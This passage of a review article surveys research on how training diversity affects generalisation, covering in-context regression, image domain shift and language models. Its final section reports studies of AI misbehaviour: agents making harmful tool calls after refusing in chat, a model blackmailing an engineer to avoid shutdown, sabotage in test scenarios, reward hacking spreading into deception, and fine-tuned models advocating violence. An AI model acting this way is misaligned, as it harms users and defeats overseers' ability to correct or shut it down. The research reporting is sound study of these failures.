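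A gradual shift could simply mean that the networks had too little practice on each task to memorise it. To check, Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and gave the networks two or four times as many prompts. The memorising estimator has the lowest training loss, so extra practice should bring a network closer to it at every M. It did so up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, extra practice made the networks more like ridge, on the training tasks as well as on new ones. These networks had already seen an average of about 3,900 prompts per task before the extra practice.

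Above the threshold, a network handles its training tasks the same way as new ones, even though a lower training loss is possible. This shortfall is the loss of precision that broad training can cause. It is close to zero when M is small, because the network memorises the training tasks, and it shrinks again when M is very large, because the two estimators give increasingly similar answers on those tasks as M grows. The shortfall must therefore be greatest at an intermediate value of M.

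Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were still recalling the training tasks, only imprecisely. They compared the networks with a blurred memorising estimator, which replaces each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks. The networks did better on new tasks than this estimator, even with the best possible amount of blur. The researchers also tested tasks partway between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the memorising estimator, but one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression even at the midpoint.

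Several things move the threshold:

- **Number of slopes.** With 8, 16 and 32 slopes per task, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. It grew in proportion to the number of slopes, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.
- **Size of the network.** A smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making the small network deeper or wider raised it, but widening the larger network had no effect.
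- **Weight decay.** A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold but made the networks less accurate.

The effect of size is awkward for developers, because a more capable network may need more variety before it stops memorising. It also means that the figure of 2¹⁴ is specific to one set-up, like the required shares of distinguishing levels in the maze experiments.

### An exact theory for a simpler network

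Nobody can yet derive these thresholds for a full transformer. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) solve a simplified version in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to compare the items in its input with one another, and linear attention leaves out the step that normalises those comparisons. On regression prompts, the simplified network essentially averages y times x over the examples to get a rough estimate of the slopes, then corrects the estimate with a matrix learned in training.

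Let d be the number of slopes and k the number of training tasks. Lu and colleagues subtract the network's error on training tasks from its error on new tasks, so a network that doesn't rely on memorised tasks has a gap of zero. For very large d, long prompts and plentiful training data, they find

gap = (1 − k/d) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if k is less than d

gap = 0 if k is greater than d

where ρ is the variance of the noise and c is the number of training prompts divided by d times the prompt length. The change comes at exactly as many tasks as slopes. With 100 slopes, 50 tasks and no noise, the gap is 0.5, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1 on new tasks. With shorter prompts the change is less abrupt, and the gap falls roughly in proportion to d/k. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with around 100 slopes agree with it.

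The number of slopes may matter because 50 tasks can span at most 50 of 100 directions. The other half make no difference to the output in any training prompt, so training does not reward the network for using them. On average, half of a new task's variance lies in those unused directions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Their linear attention network can solve any task that combines directions from training, even if that combination had zero probability in training, but its error grows as a task tilts away from the training directions.

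In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) give every training example its own task and derive exactly how the parameters of a linear attention network change during training. From this they calculate the network's errors on training and test prompts at any moment. They also relate the shift between memorising and generalising to the curvature of the training loss as a function of the parameters.

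For eight slopes, the formula would put the change at about eight tasks, but the full transformers needed more than 16,000. The theory assumes a large d, which may explain part of the difference. A more important reason is probably that linear attention has only about d² adjustable numbers and cannot store a long list of tasks. Once the training tasks cover every direction, it can do little except generalise, whereas a full transformer can keep memorising long after that point. In both results, the threshold grows in proportion to the number of slopes, and Lu and colleagues found the same scaling when they trained full transformers.

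The harm from broader training depends on the learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two types of learner on outputs that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The study kept the number of prompts fixed and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192. A kernel learner, whose features stay fixed, improved on new tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks. For a learner that adapts its features, the main effect was better performance on new tasks.

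### Networks that generalise and then stop

Memorising gives a lower training loss than ridge for any finite number of tasks, so it is not obvious why a network should ever learn ridge. Some networks learn it and later lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on tasks with eight slopes. By the end of training, networks with up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorising estimator and networks with 362 or more behaved like ridge. But with 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge and then rose again. (These numbers are far below 2¹⁴ partly because they answer a different question. Carroll and colleagues looked at which estimator the finished network resembled, while Raventós and colleagues looked at the direction in which more data moved it.)

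Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, after n examples, the solution with the smaller value of

n × loss + λ × log n

wins, where λ measures how complex the solution is. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can win early but, as in Marty and colleagues' compression argument, gives way to a more accurate one as examples accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 20. Memorising then wins after about 20,000 examples. More training tasks shrink its advantage in loss, and if that advantage is only 0.001, it wins after about 250,000.

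Transformers learn by gradient descent, so the formula is only a guide. When Carroll and colleagues estimated λ in their trained networks, it rose with the number of tasks and, as the explanation requires, passed the value for ridge at about the point where the reversals began. However, it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The formula also implies that networks should always eventually abandon ridge, and Carroll and colleagues leave open why those trained on many tasks never did.

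*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. It models a network's output as a mixture of the two estimators, where the share of each depends on its loss, its complexity and the length of training. An estimator's complexity is the compressed size of the code and data it needs, which for the memorising estimator includes the list of tasks. With three fitted constants, the mixture accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' outputs. Wider networks memorised more, which agrees with the effect of size on the threshold.

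Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, longer training only moves a network towards ridge. In their regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, the distance to ridge kept shrinking, but the distance to the memorising estimator shrank faster, so they expect these networks to switch to it eventually. Both sets of measurements can be right, because the disagreement is about what would happen after the runs end. However, many of their own networks levelled off before they had fully switched to the memorising estimator, which counts against their prediction.

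A study of a different task suggests how both sides could be partly right. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers to continue sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A network can generalise by finding earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and checking what followed them. Or it can memorise the chains, identify which one produced the sequence and recall its probabilities. The researchers found two thresholds:

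| Number of chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises without first learning the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns the general method, then replaces it with memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the general method |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the general method relative to how quickly it memorises. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. With 94 chains, some networks learned the general method and others never did, although they differed only in their random seed. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. In a reduced model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer cut the limit by a factor of ten.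 The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long the general method lasted at smaller K, and a second estimate is about 5,000.

If regression works in the same way, some networks that appear to have learned the general method will memorise the training tasks if trained for longer, while others lack the capacity to do so. A developer who tests only on training tasks would not notice the switch, because performance on those tasks keeps improving while performance on new tasks gets worse. Stopping early can preserve the general method, but the right time to stop depends on the number of training tasks. In Raventós and colleagues' small networks, when the number of tasks, M, was below the threshold, the time at which a network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled it.

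### Many tasks from a narrow range

All these experiments concern the number of tasks, but the range of the tasks matters too. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used tasks with ten slopes and fixed the length of w at 1, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. In their main experiment, they drew a new task for every training prompt, but only from within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. An angle of 180° covers the whole sphere.

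Networks trained on angles below about 120° solved new tasks inside their training range but failed outside it. From about 120° upwards, they solved tasks anywhere on the sphere, including those opposite the centre of their training range. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

The missing part of the sphere is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so the region within 120° of a point contains about 94% of the surface, and the region within 135° contains more than 99%. The networks extended their method to the tasks least like those in training, but only after training covered nearly all the others. Missing directions can't explain the failures below 120° either, because the tasks in even a narrow cap together span all ten dimensions. Kwon and colleagues' result for linear attention therefore does not carry over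 directly to full transformers.

On short prompts inside their range, the specialised networks beat ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the slopes. Knowing that the answer lies in a small region helps a lot when there are few examples. The networks that had learned to solve tasks everywhere performed about as well as least squares, so they lacked this advantage.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the number of tasks and the range the tasks came from. Networks trained on few tasks solved only those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range also solved new tasks within that range, but only networks trained on many tasks from a wide range solved tasks from any range. Adding tasks without widening the range is like adding CoinRun levels that all have the coin at the end.

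### What the setting leaves out

The regression experiments are easy to interpret partly because one simple rule solves every task. Ridge regression makes cautious estimates at first, but with enough examples it gets as close as one likes to any set of slopes. Breadth makes it slow to start, like the robot that works out a hidden property from its first few actions. The forager that eats every mushroom has a worse problem, because eating more mushrooms doesn't help while it has only one category for them. The regression experiments therefore show how breadth can reduce precision, but not how a coarse category can hide a distinction that matters.

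The inputs also come from the same distribution in training and in every test. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which linear attention networks performed poorly when the input distribution changed within a prompt, even though the tasks stayed linear. A network above the task threshold could still fail this way.

Every training task is also equally common, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. In Carroll and colleagues' theory of classification, a network at first relies on the prompt for rare classes, because it has trained on too few examples of them to do better from memory, and later memorises them. A network trained on a few common tasks and thousands of rare ones might memorise some and use a general method for the rest, in which case a single threshold would not describe it.

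The result is also hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues chose the number of tasks, M, in their regression experiments, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them. The same text might contain a million tasks if every question is a separate task, or a few dozen if all translation counts as one task and all arithmetic as another.

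## Does more varied data cure the failures in image recognition?

Photographs are as hard to divide into tasks as text is, but they often come with a record of where they were taken. Researchers can therefore train a network on pictures from some places, test it on pictures from others, and check whether adding more places to the training set helps.

### Animals in familiar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one spot and take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, so a network can easily learn the place along with the animal. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this effect in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on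 pictures from nine new locations with a similar mix of species.

| What the network received | Errors at training locations | Errors at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the area around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background roughly halved the network's errors at both familiar and new locations, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new ones. The cropped pictures still showed some background, as well as the camera's lighting and angle, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes of the remaining gap.

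The category "animal" carried over to new locations much better than categories such as "bobcat". A detector that only had to draw a box around each animal, without naming the species, scored about 77 out of 100 at the training locations and 71 at new ones. When it could use short sequences of pictures, the difference was less than one point.

More pictures from the same cameras did not solve the problem. Accuracy on cropped pictures of animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap in accuracy between training and new locations to narrow with many more than ten.

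A practical answer is to accept that the classifier will not transfer and to train a new one for each new region. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) combines a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. The 2018 pictures are still used to test transfer, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which pairs them with pictures from the African savanna.

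### Training on several sources, testing on another

The camera experiment is an example of domain generalisation, in which a system trains on several domains and is then tested on a new one. Researchers usually leave one domain out of training, test the system on it, and repeat this for each domain.

Ordinary training pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Some methods also use information about which domain each example came from, usually to find something that stays the same across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. If grass goes with cows 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, the best weight for grass differs between the two, so IRM should discard grass and keep the animal's shape. CORAL pushes the network to produce features with the same averages and correlations in every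 domain.

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, each tested under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training on seven collections of images, including some of the camera-trap pictures. The comparison used a test suite called DomainBed and required training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The best of the eight methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%.

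Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered copies of the training pictures. They acknowledge that the special methods might improve with the same changes.

The comparison also showed that accuracy on the training domains can fail to identify the settings that work best on a new domain. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses in one domain. Every method scored about 52% when the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. When they let each method try 20 settings and chose by accuracy on the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Choosing this way isn't possible in a real deployment, because there are no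 labelled pictures from the hidden domain.

### Shifts from real applications

Some of DomainBed's tests are artificial, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some cartoons to train on. The WILDS benchmark uses shifts that arise in real applications, and Koh and colleagues tried to measure how much each shift hurts performance. A network trained on European wheat fields might do badly on North American ones only because the plants there grow closer together and are harder to count. Where they had enough data, they therefore compared a network trained partly on pictures from the new setting with one trained without them, and tested both on the same pictures.

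The table shows five of the ten datasets. The last column gives the best result among CORAL, IRM and group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

| Task and shift | Without the shift | With the shift, ordinary training | With the shift, best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Land use, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
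| Code completion, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

(The scores are percentages, but the first row uses a measure that gives every species equal weight, and the figure without the shift in the last row is average accuracy.)

The special methods made a large difference only for toxic comments. Every group in that test already appeared in the training data, with labels, so a method could give more weight to the neglected groups.

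*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests a reason for the disappointing results. Most special methods add a penalty to the ordinary training objective, which may make the network fit its training data less well. The poorer fit can lower accuracy in the new domain by more than the penalty raises it. The paper proposes applying the penalty only to the extent that it does not worsen the fit.

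Recent papers still treat both benchmarks as standard. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing, and builds a similar suite for systems that combine several kinds of input. But the tests have also drawn criticism. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the networks usually start from pretrained weights, which may already carry information about the hidden domain. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods that did well on Waterbirds, which uses birds pasted onto backgrounds, tended to do worse on another benchmark, NICO++.

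Methods can still make large gains on a single benchmark. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels. The method slightly alters each training picture and gives more weight to those whose classification flips, because a network's classification of a memorised exception tends to flip more easily than that of a case that fits its general rule. Since results differ between benchmarks, this gain is weak evidence of how well the method would work with a new camera or hospital.

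### Accuracy on the line

If special methods rarely help, perhaps developers should just build better classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the evidence for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy after a shift. They rescaled the accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. When the two rescaled accuracies were plotted against each other, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line for many datasets.

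Accuracy on shifted data was usually lower than ordinary accuracy, but the two rose together. The linear fit between them was nearly perfect (R² = 0.996) for a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, and R² was 0.984 for land use in satellite images. For animals at new cameras, it was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 among those trained from scratch. Larger models, longer training and more data from the same source only moved a model along the fitted line.

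Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A classifier scores each point along a direction θ of length 1, so its accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the push hardly matters. That leaves

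shifted accuracy ≈ Φ((α/γ) × θ·μ / σ)

All classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, accuracy falls after the shift from 90% to about 82%, from 95% to 88%, and from 99% to 95%.

The derivation assumes that the push is unrelated to the classifier, so the line should no longer hold when the two are related. For example, when a background reverses its link with the label, the push is along a direction that some classifiers use heavily and others ignore. Classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy can then differ widely in accuracy after the shift. Pretraining can also raise accuracy after the shift above what the line predicts, if the extra data contain information about the shift.

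The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and new data can also weaken when the correlations within the data change. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, the line fitted poorly (R² = 0.44). With noise that had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. They found no linear relation for tumour images from a new hospital, where models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Mislabelled training data can also disrupt the relation. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), it reversed on satellite images when networks fitted the wrong labels, but held when training stopped before they had fitted them.

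Researchers often choose between models by their accuracy on ordinary data, which is a problem when higher accuracy there goes with lower accuracy after the data shifts. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where the most accurate models after a shift were not the most accurate before it. Anyone who keeps only the top scorers on ordinary data will discard these models without testing them on shifted data.

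### What the line can hide

Even a good line can hide a group of pictures on which better models do worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the usual cues work for 84% of the shifted pictures and mislead for the other 16%. A weaker model classifies 80% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly, while a better model classifies 90% and 40% correctly. Overall accuracy still rises from 75% to 82%.

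In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched data from DomainBed and WILDS, as well as chest X-rays, for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. On pictures from one held-out camera, ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 across models, but on 1,000 of those pictures (16%) the correlation was −0.77. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on about three-quarters of the images.

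A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the pictures using one set of models and measured the correlation on another. Randomly chosen pictures still showed a positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, which suggests that the selected groups were not merely difficult. It is less clear what misled the models. AI-generated captions pointed to frost, glare and motion blur in the camera pictures, but the researchers did not find this way of describing the groups reliable.

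*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that most leading benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on spurious features. It argues that if a shift reversed the spurious correlations that models rely on, models with higher accuracy on ordinary data would not keep scoring higher on shifted data. On this view, ordinary training won many of the comparisons because the benchmarks rarely penalised models for using shortcuts. The results are still useful to someone whose deployment resembles one of the benchmarks, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to ignore backgrounds.

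### The case for more varied data

WILDS provides some of the most direct evidence that varied training data helps. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training pictures of wheat with pictures from the new places, accuracy in those places rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. A similar swap for land use raised accuracy in the region where it was lowest from 32.3% to 48.6%. The networks could evidently learn a rule that covered both settings, and had failed only because they lacked examples from the new one.

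In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) argues that more varied training data helps even with cases that remain absent from training, and that diversity matters separately from the size of the dataset or the design of the network. In one set of experiments, networks had to recognise both an object's category and the angle of view. Madan and colleagues trained them on more combinations of category and angle while keeping the number of pictures the same. Accuracy on combinations that the networks had never seen rose substantially. Some of the networks' internal units came to respond to a category from any angle, which would explain the improvement on unseen combinations.

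The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible answers, without training on the task. On many shifted versions of ImageNet, it scored far higher than expected for ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on the original ImageNet. Researchers call this advantage effective robustness.

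CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), varying the size of the training set, the source of the pictures, the use of language in training and in testing, and the training objective. The source of the pictures accounted for most of the gain in robustness. A CLIP-style model trained on ImageNet pictures with their original captions was about as robust as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The captions therefore mattered mainly because they let developers use a much more varied collection of pictures.

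### When added data hurt

As in the coin and cheese experiments, variety helps only if it breaks the misleading link. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST. Adding a training domain with the same link between colour and label left accuracy very poor in the domain where that link was reversed. The worst accuracy came much closer to the rest when the added domain also had the reversed link.

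Adding a dataset can even introduce a misleading feature. *When More is Less* (Compton et al., 2023) reported such cases using four public chest X-ray datasets and nine diagnoses. In 43% of the combinations tested, a network trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than a network trained on data from only one of them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. At hospital A, 10% of patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 50% do. Each hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on its images. A network trained only on images from A can't use the mark to detect disease, because every image has it. In the pooled data, an image with B's mark is five times as likely to show the disease as one with A's, so the network can improve its average accuracy by calling doubtful images from B diseased and doubtful images from A healthy. It then misses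 more of the sick patients at A and raises more false alarms at B, even though the mark doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

Here the narrower training, on data from a single hospital, had kept the network from using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Balancing the share of sick patients across hospitals removes this particular link between hospital and disease, but Compton and colleagues found that it only sometimes restored performance.

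Mixing sources can also weaken a robust model without creating a new shortcut. For the 2022 paper *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six public collections of captioned pictures, separately and in combination. No collection was best for every shift, and combining them tended to dilute the robustness that the best one gave alone. A robot trained on too many bodies makes a similar compromise, but here the mixture reduced robustness to new conditions, which breadth is supposed to provide. The result is consistent with the finding that CLIP's data made it robust, since both studies trace robustness to the choice of pictures, but it counts against the idea that developers can make a model robust by adding whatever data they can find.

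### Were the new pictures new?

Sketches and paintings are a fair test of generalisation for a network trained on photographs, but they may not be for CLIP, which was trained on web data that contains many of them. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted pictures from LAION, a large public collection from the web, into one training set of natural photographs and another of drawings, paintings and similar renditions. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than CLIP's usual results would suggest, so a large part of its apparent generalisation came from training on pictures in the same style.

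An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggested the opposite. They removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures, until the remaining ones were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's pictures are. CLIP's accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. Together, the two results suggest that CLIP benefits greatly from training pictures in the same style as the test pictures but does not need near-copies of them.

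The same doubt applies to newer models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the groups of pictures where better classifiers had done worse, and the positive correlation returned, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They decline to call this robustness because the models may have been trained on these public datasets, including the test pictures. In a Stanford HAI article, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also questions the common assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accurate results in deployment.

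For many users, it makes no difference whether a model generalises to sketches or has simply seen many of them. The distinction matters for images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new kind of medical scanner. A model's success on web-like tests doesn't reliably predict its performance on such images, because its varied training data may have included images similar to those in the tests.

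### A perfect score without the expected features

A high score does not establish what a network has learned, even when the test cases are certainly new. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built small puzzles in the style of ARC, a collection of reasoning problems on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a red or blue object in one of two shapes, with an instruction to move it in one of two directions, and the network has to draw the result. The networks trained on four of the eight possible combinations of shape, colour and direction. Of the other four, three differed from the nearest training combination in one respect and one differed in two.

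Three standard networks learned the training combinations perfectly. One of them, a transformer, got about 40% right on new combinations that differed from these in one respect, and the other two got 10% or less. None produced a correct picture for the combination that differed in two respects. A network the researchers designed for the purpose scored 100% on all the new combinations.

This network copies pixels from the input to the output, and its design favours copying whole rows and columns together. When the researchers displayed which pixel went where, they saw blocks of rows and columns, and nothing that corresponded to an object. They then trained a network of the same design on puzzles that required rotating the object instead of moving it. It solved only some of the new combinations, because rotation does not keep rows and columns together.

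A tester who saw only the perfect score might have concluded that the network had separate categories for objects and actions and could combine them freely. The rotation puzzles and the display of copied pixels ruled this out. Still, shifting rows and columns is a good rule for moving an object, so it is fair to say that the network had learned the right thing for the task it was given. The researchers also built in the bias themselves, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such rules.

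## Do language models fail in the same two ways?

Nobody can list everything that varies in the text used to train a language model, as an experimenter can for a gridworld. Researchers pick something that stayed fairly constant during one stage of training, such as the format of the conversations, and change it in a test. They have found both kinds of failure this way. They have also found that training a model on one narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects, which is harder to classify as either kind.

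### "What's 6?"

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. Gopher's parameters stayed fixed, so the ten dialogues took the place of a training set.

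The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher generated the right number of questions when there were one or three, so it hadn't simply learned to generate two every time. But when the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the person supplied the 6.

The rule it picked up seems to be "ask about every unknown, but ask at least one question before answering". That rule and the intended one agree whenever an expression contains an unknown, so only the expressions without unknowns could tell them apart. The prompt even stated in words that the computer gives the value once all the variables are known. Ten examples outweighed that sentence. (Gopher also made arithmetic mistakes, such as answering −4 for 6 + u when u was −4. Those are capability failures and have nothing to do with the needless question.)

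This is a clear case because we can see exactly what the ten examples held constant, though Gopher is long out of date and the researchers designed the test to produce this failure.

### How many kinds of instruction are enough?

Developers want a model to follow instructions that were not in its training data. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) measures how much variety this takes in a very simple setting. Small six-layer transformers learned to rewrite sequences of symbols using replacement rules, each of which counted as one instruction. Every network trained on a million examples in total, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

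Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never applied a new one, even with thousands of examples per rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful per rule. The change was very sharp and came at about 400 rules, much like the threshold in the number of regression tasks.

A follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), added instructions that could not be satisfied, which made up 10% to 50% of the training set. The networks still learned to follow new instructions after training on about 400 different ones. The paper concludes that training data for instruction-following should cover many domains, since more examples of the same instructions don't help.

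The figure of 400 comes from tiny networks and instructions of a single type, so it is weak evidence of how many instructions a commercial model needs. Instructions in ordinary language are also as hard to count as tasks are.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A language model becomes an agent when it can call tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or change a file. Developers have taught models to refuse harmful requests mostly in conversation. Those refusals should carry over to tool use if the model learned to refuse harmful requests in general, but may not if it learned something closer to "write a refusal when someone asks for something harmful in a chat".

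Several studies from 2026 suggest that the learned rule is often closer to the second. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that refuses a request for patient records in its text but fetches them anyway with a tool call. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model properly refused prompts in a text-only setting but committed many more violations on the same prompts once it had tools. The tools must therefore account for the difference.

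*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a larger test, with 2,304 prompts and five models. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools, and in the worst cases models made the tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, and mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe, so something besides a missing refusal must be involved.

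Anthropic traced a more dramatic failure to the same gap in training. In one of its fictional test scenarios, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from its original training text.

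They now think the gap is largely responsible. At the time, nearly all the safety training used ordinary chats without tools. Improving the safety data alone reduced the misbehaviour, and further reinforcement learning did not bring it back, though it should have if the rewards were at fault. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that when the company reran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

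In a test where the agent can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. If so, the safety training had tied good behaviour to a category something like "Claude, in a chat", which is much narrower than the developers intended.

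The CoinRun agent, outside its training levels, pursued a proxy it had learned in those levels. A language model goes through other stages of training before safety training, so its behavior in situations that safety training didn't cover may come from the text used in those earlier stages.

Safety training can also correct a model's behaviour in chat but not in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), studied an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in real training environments and had become deceptive and destructive more generally. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

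### Narrow training with broad effects

In all these cases, good behaviour spread less far than developers wanted, but bad behaviour can spread much further than expected. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes and not mentioning them. When they asked it about other things, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, whereas the original model never did.

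In the control experiment, the same kind of insecure code appeared as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared. The code was almost identical, so the model must have been learning from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Here the model learned a broad category from narrow data. "Write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be harmful" both fit the training examples perfectly. Nothing in the data favours either rule, just as nothing in CoinRun's training levels favoured the coin over the end of the level.

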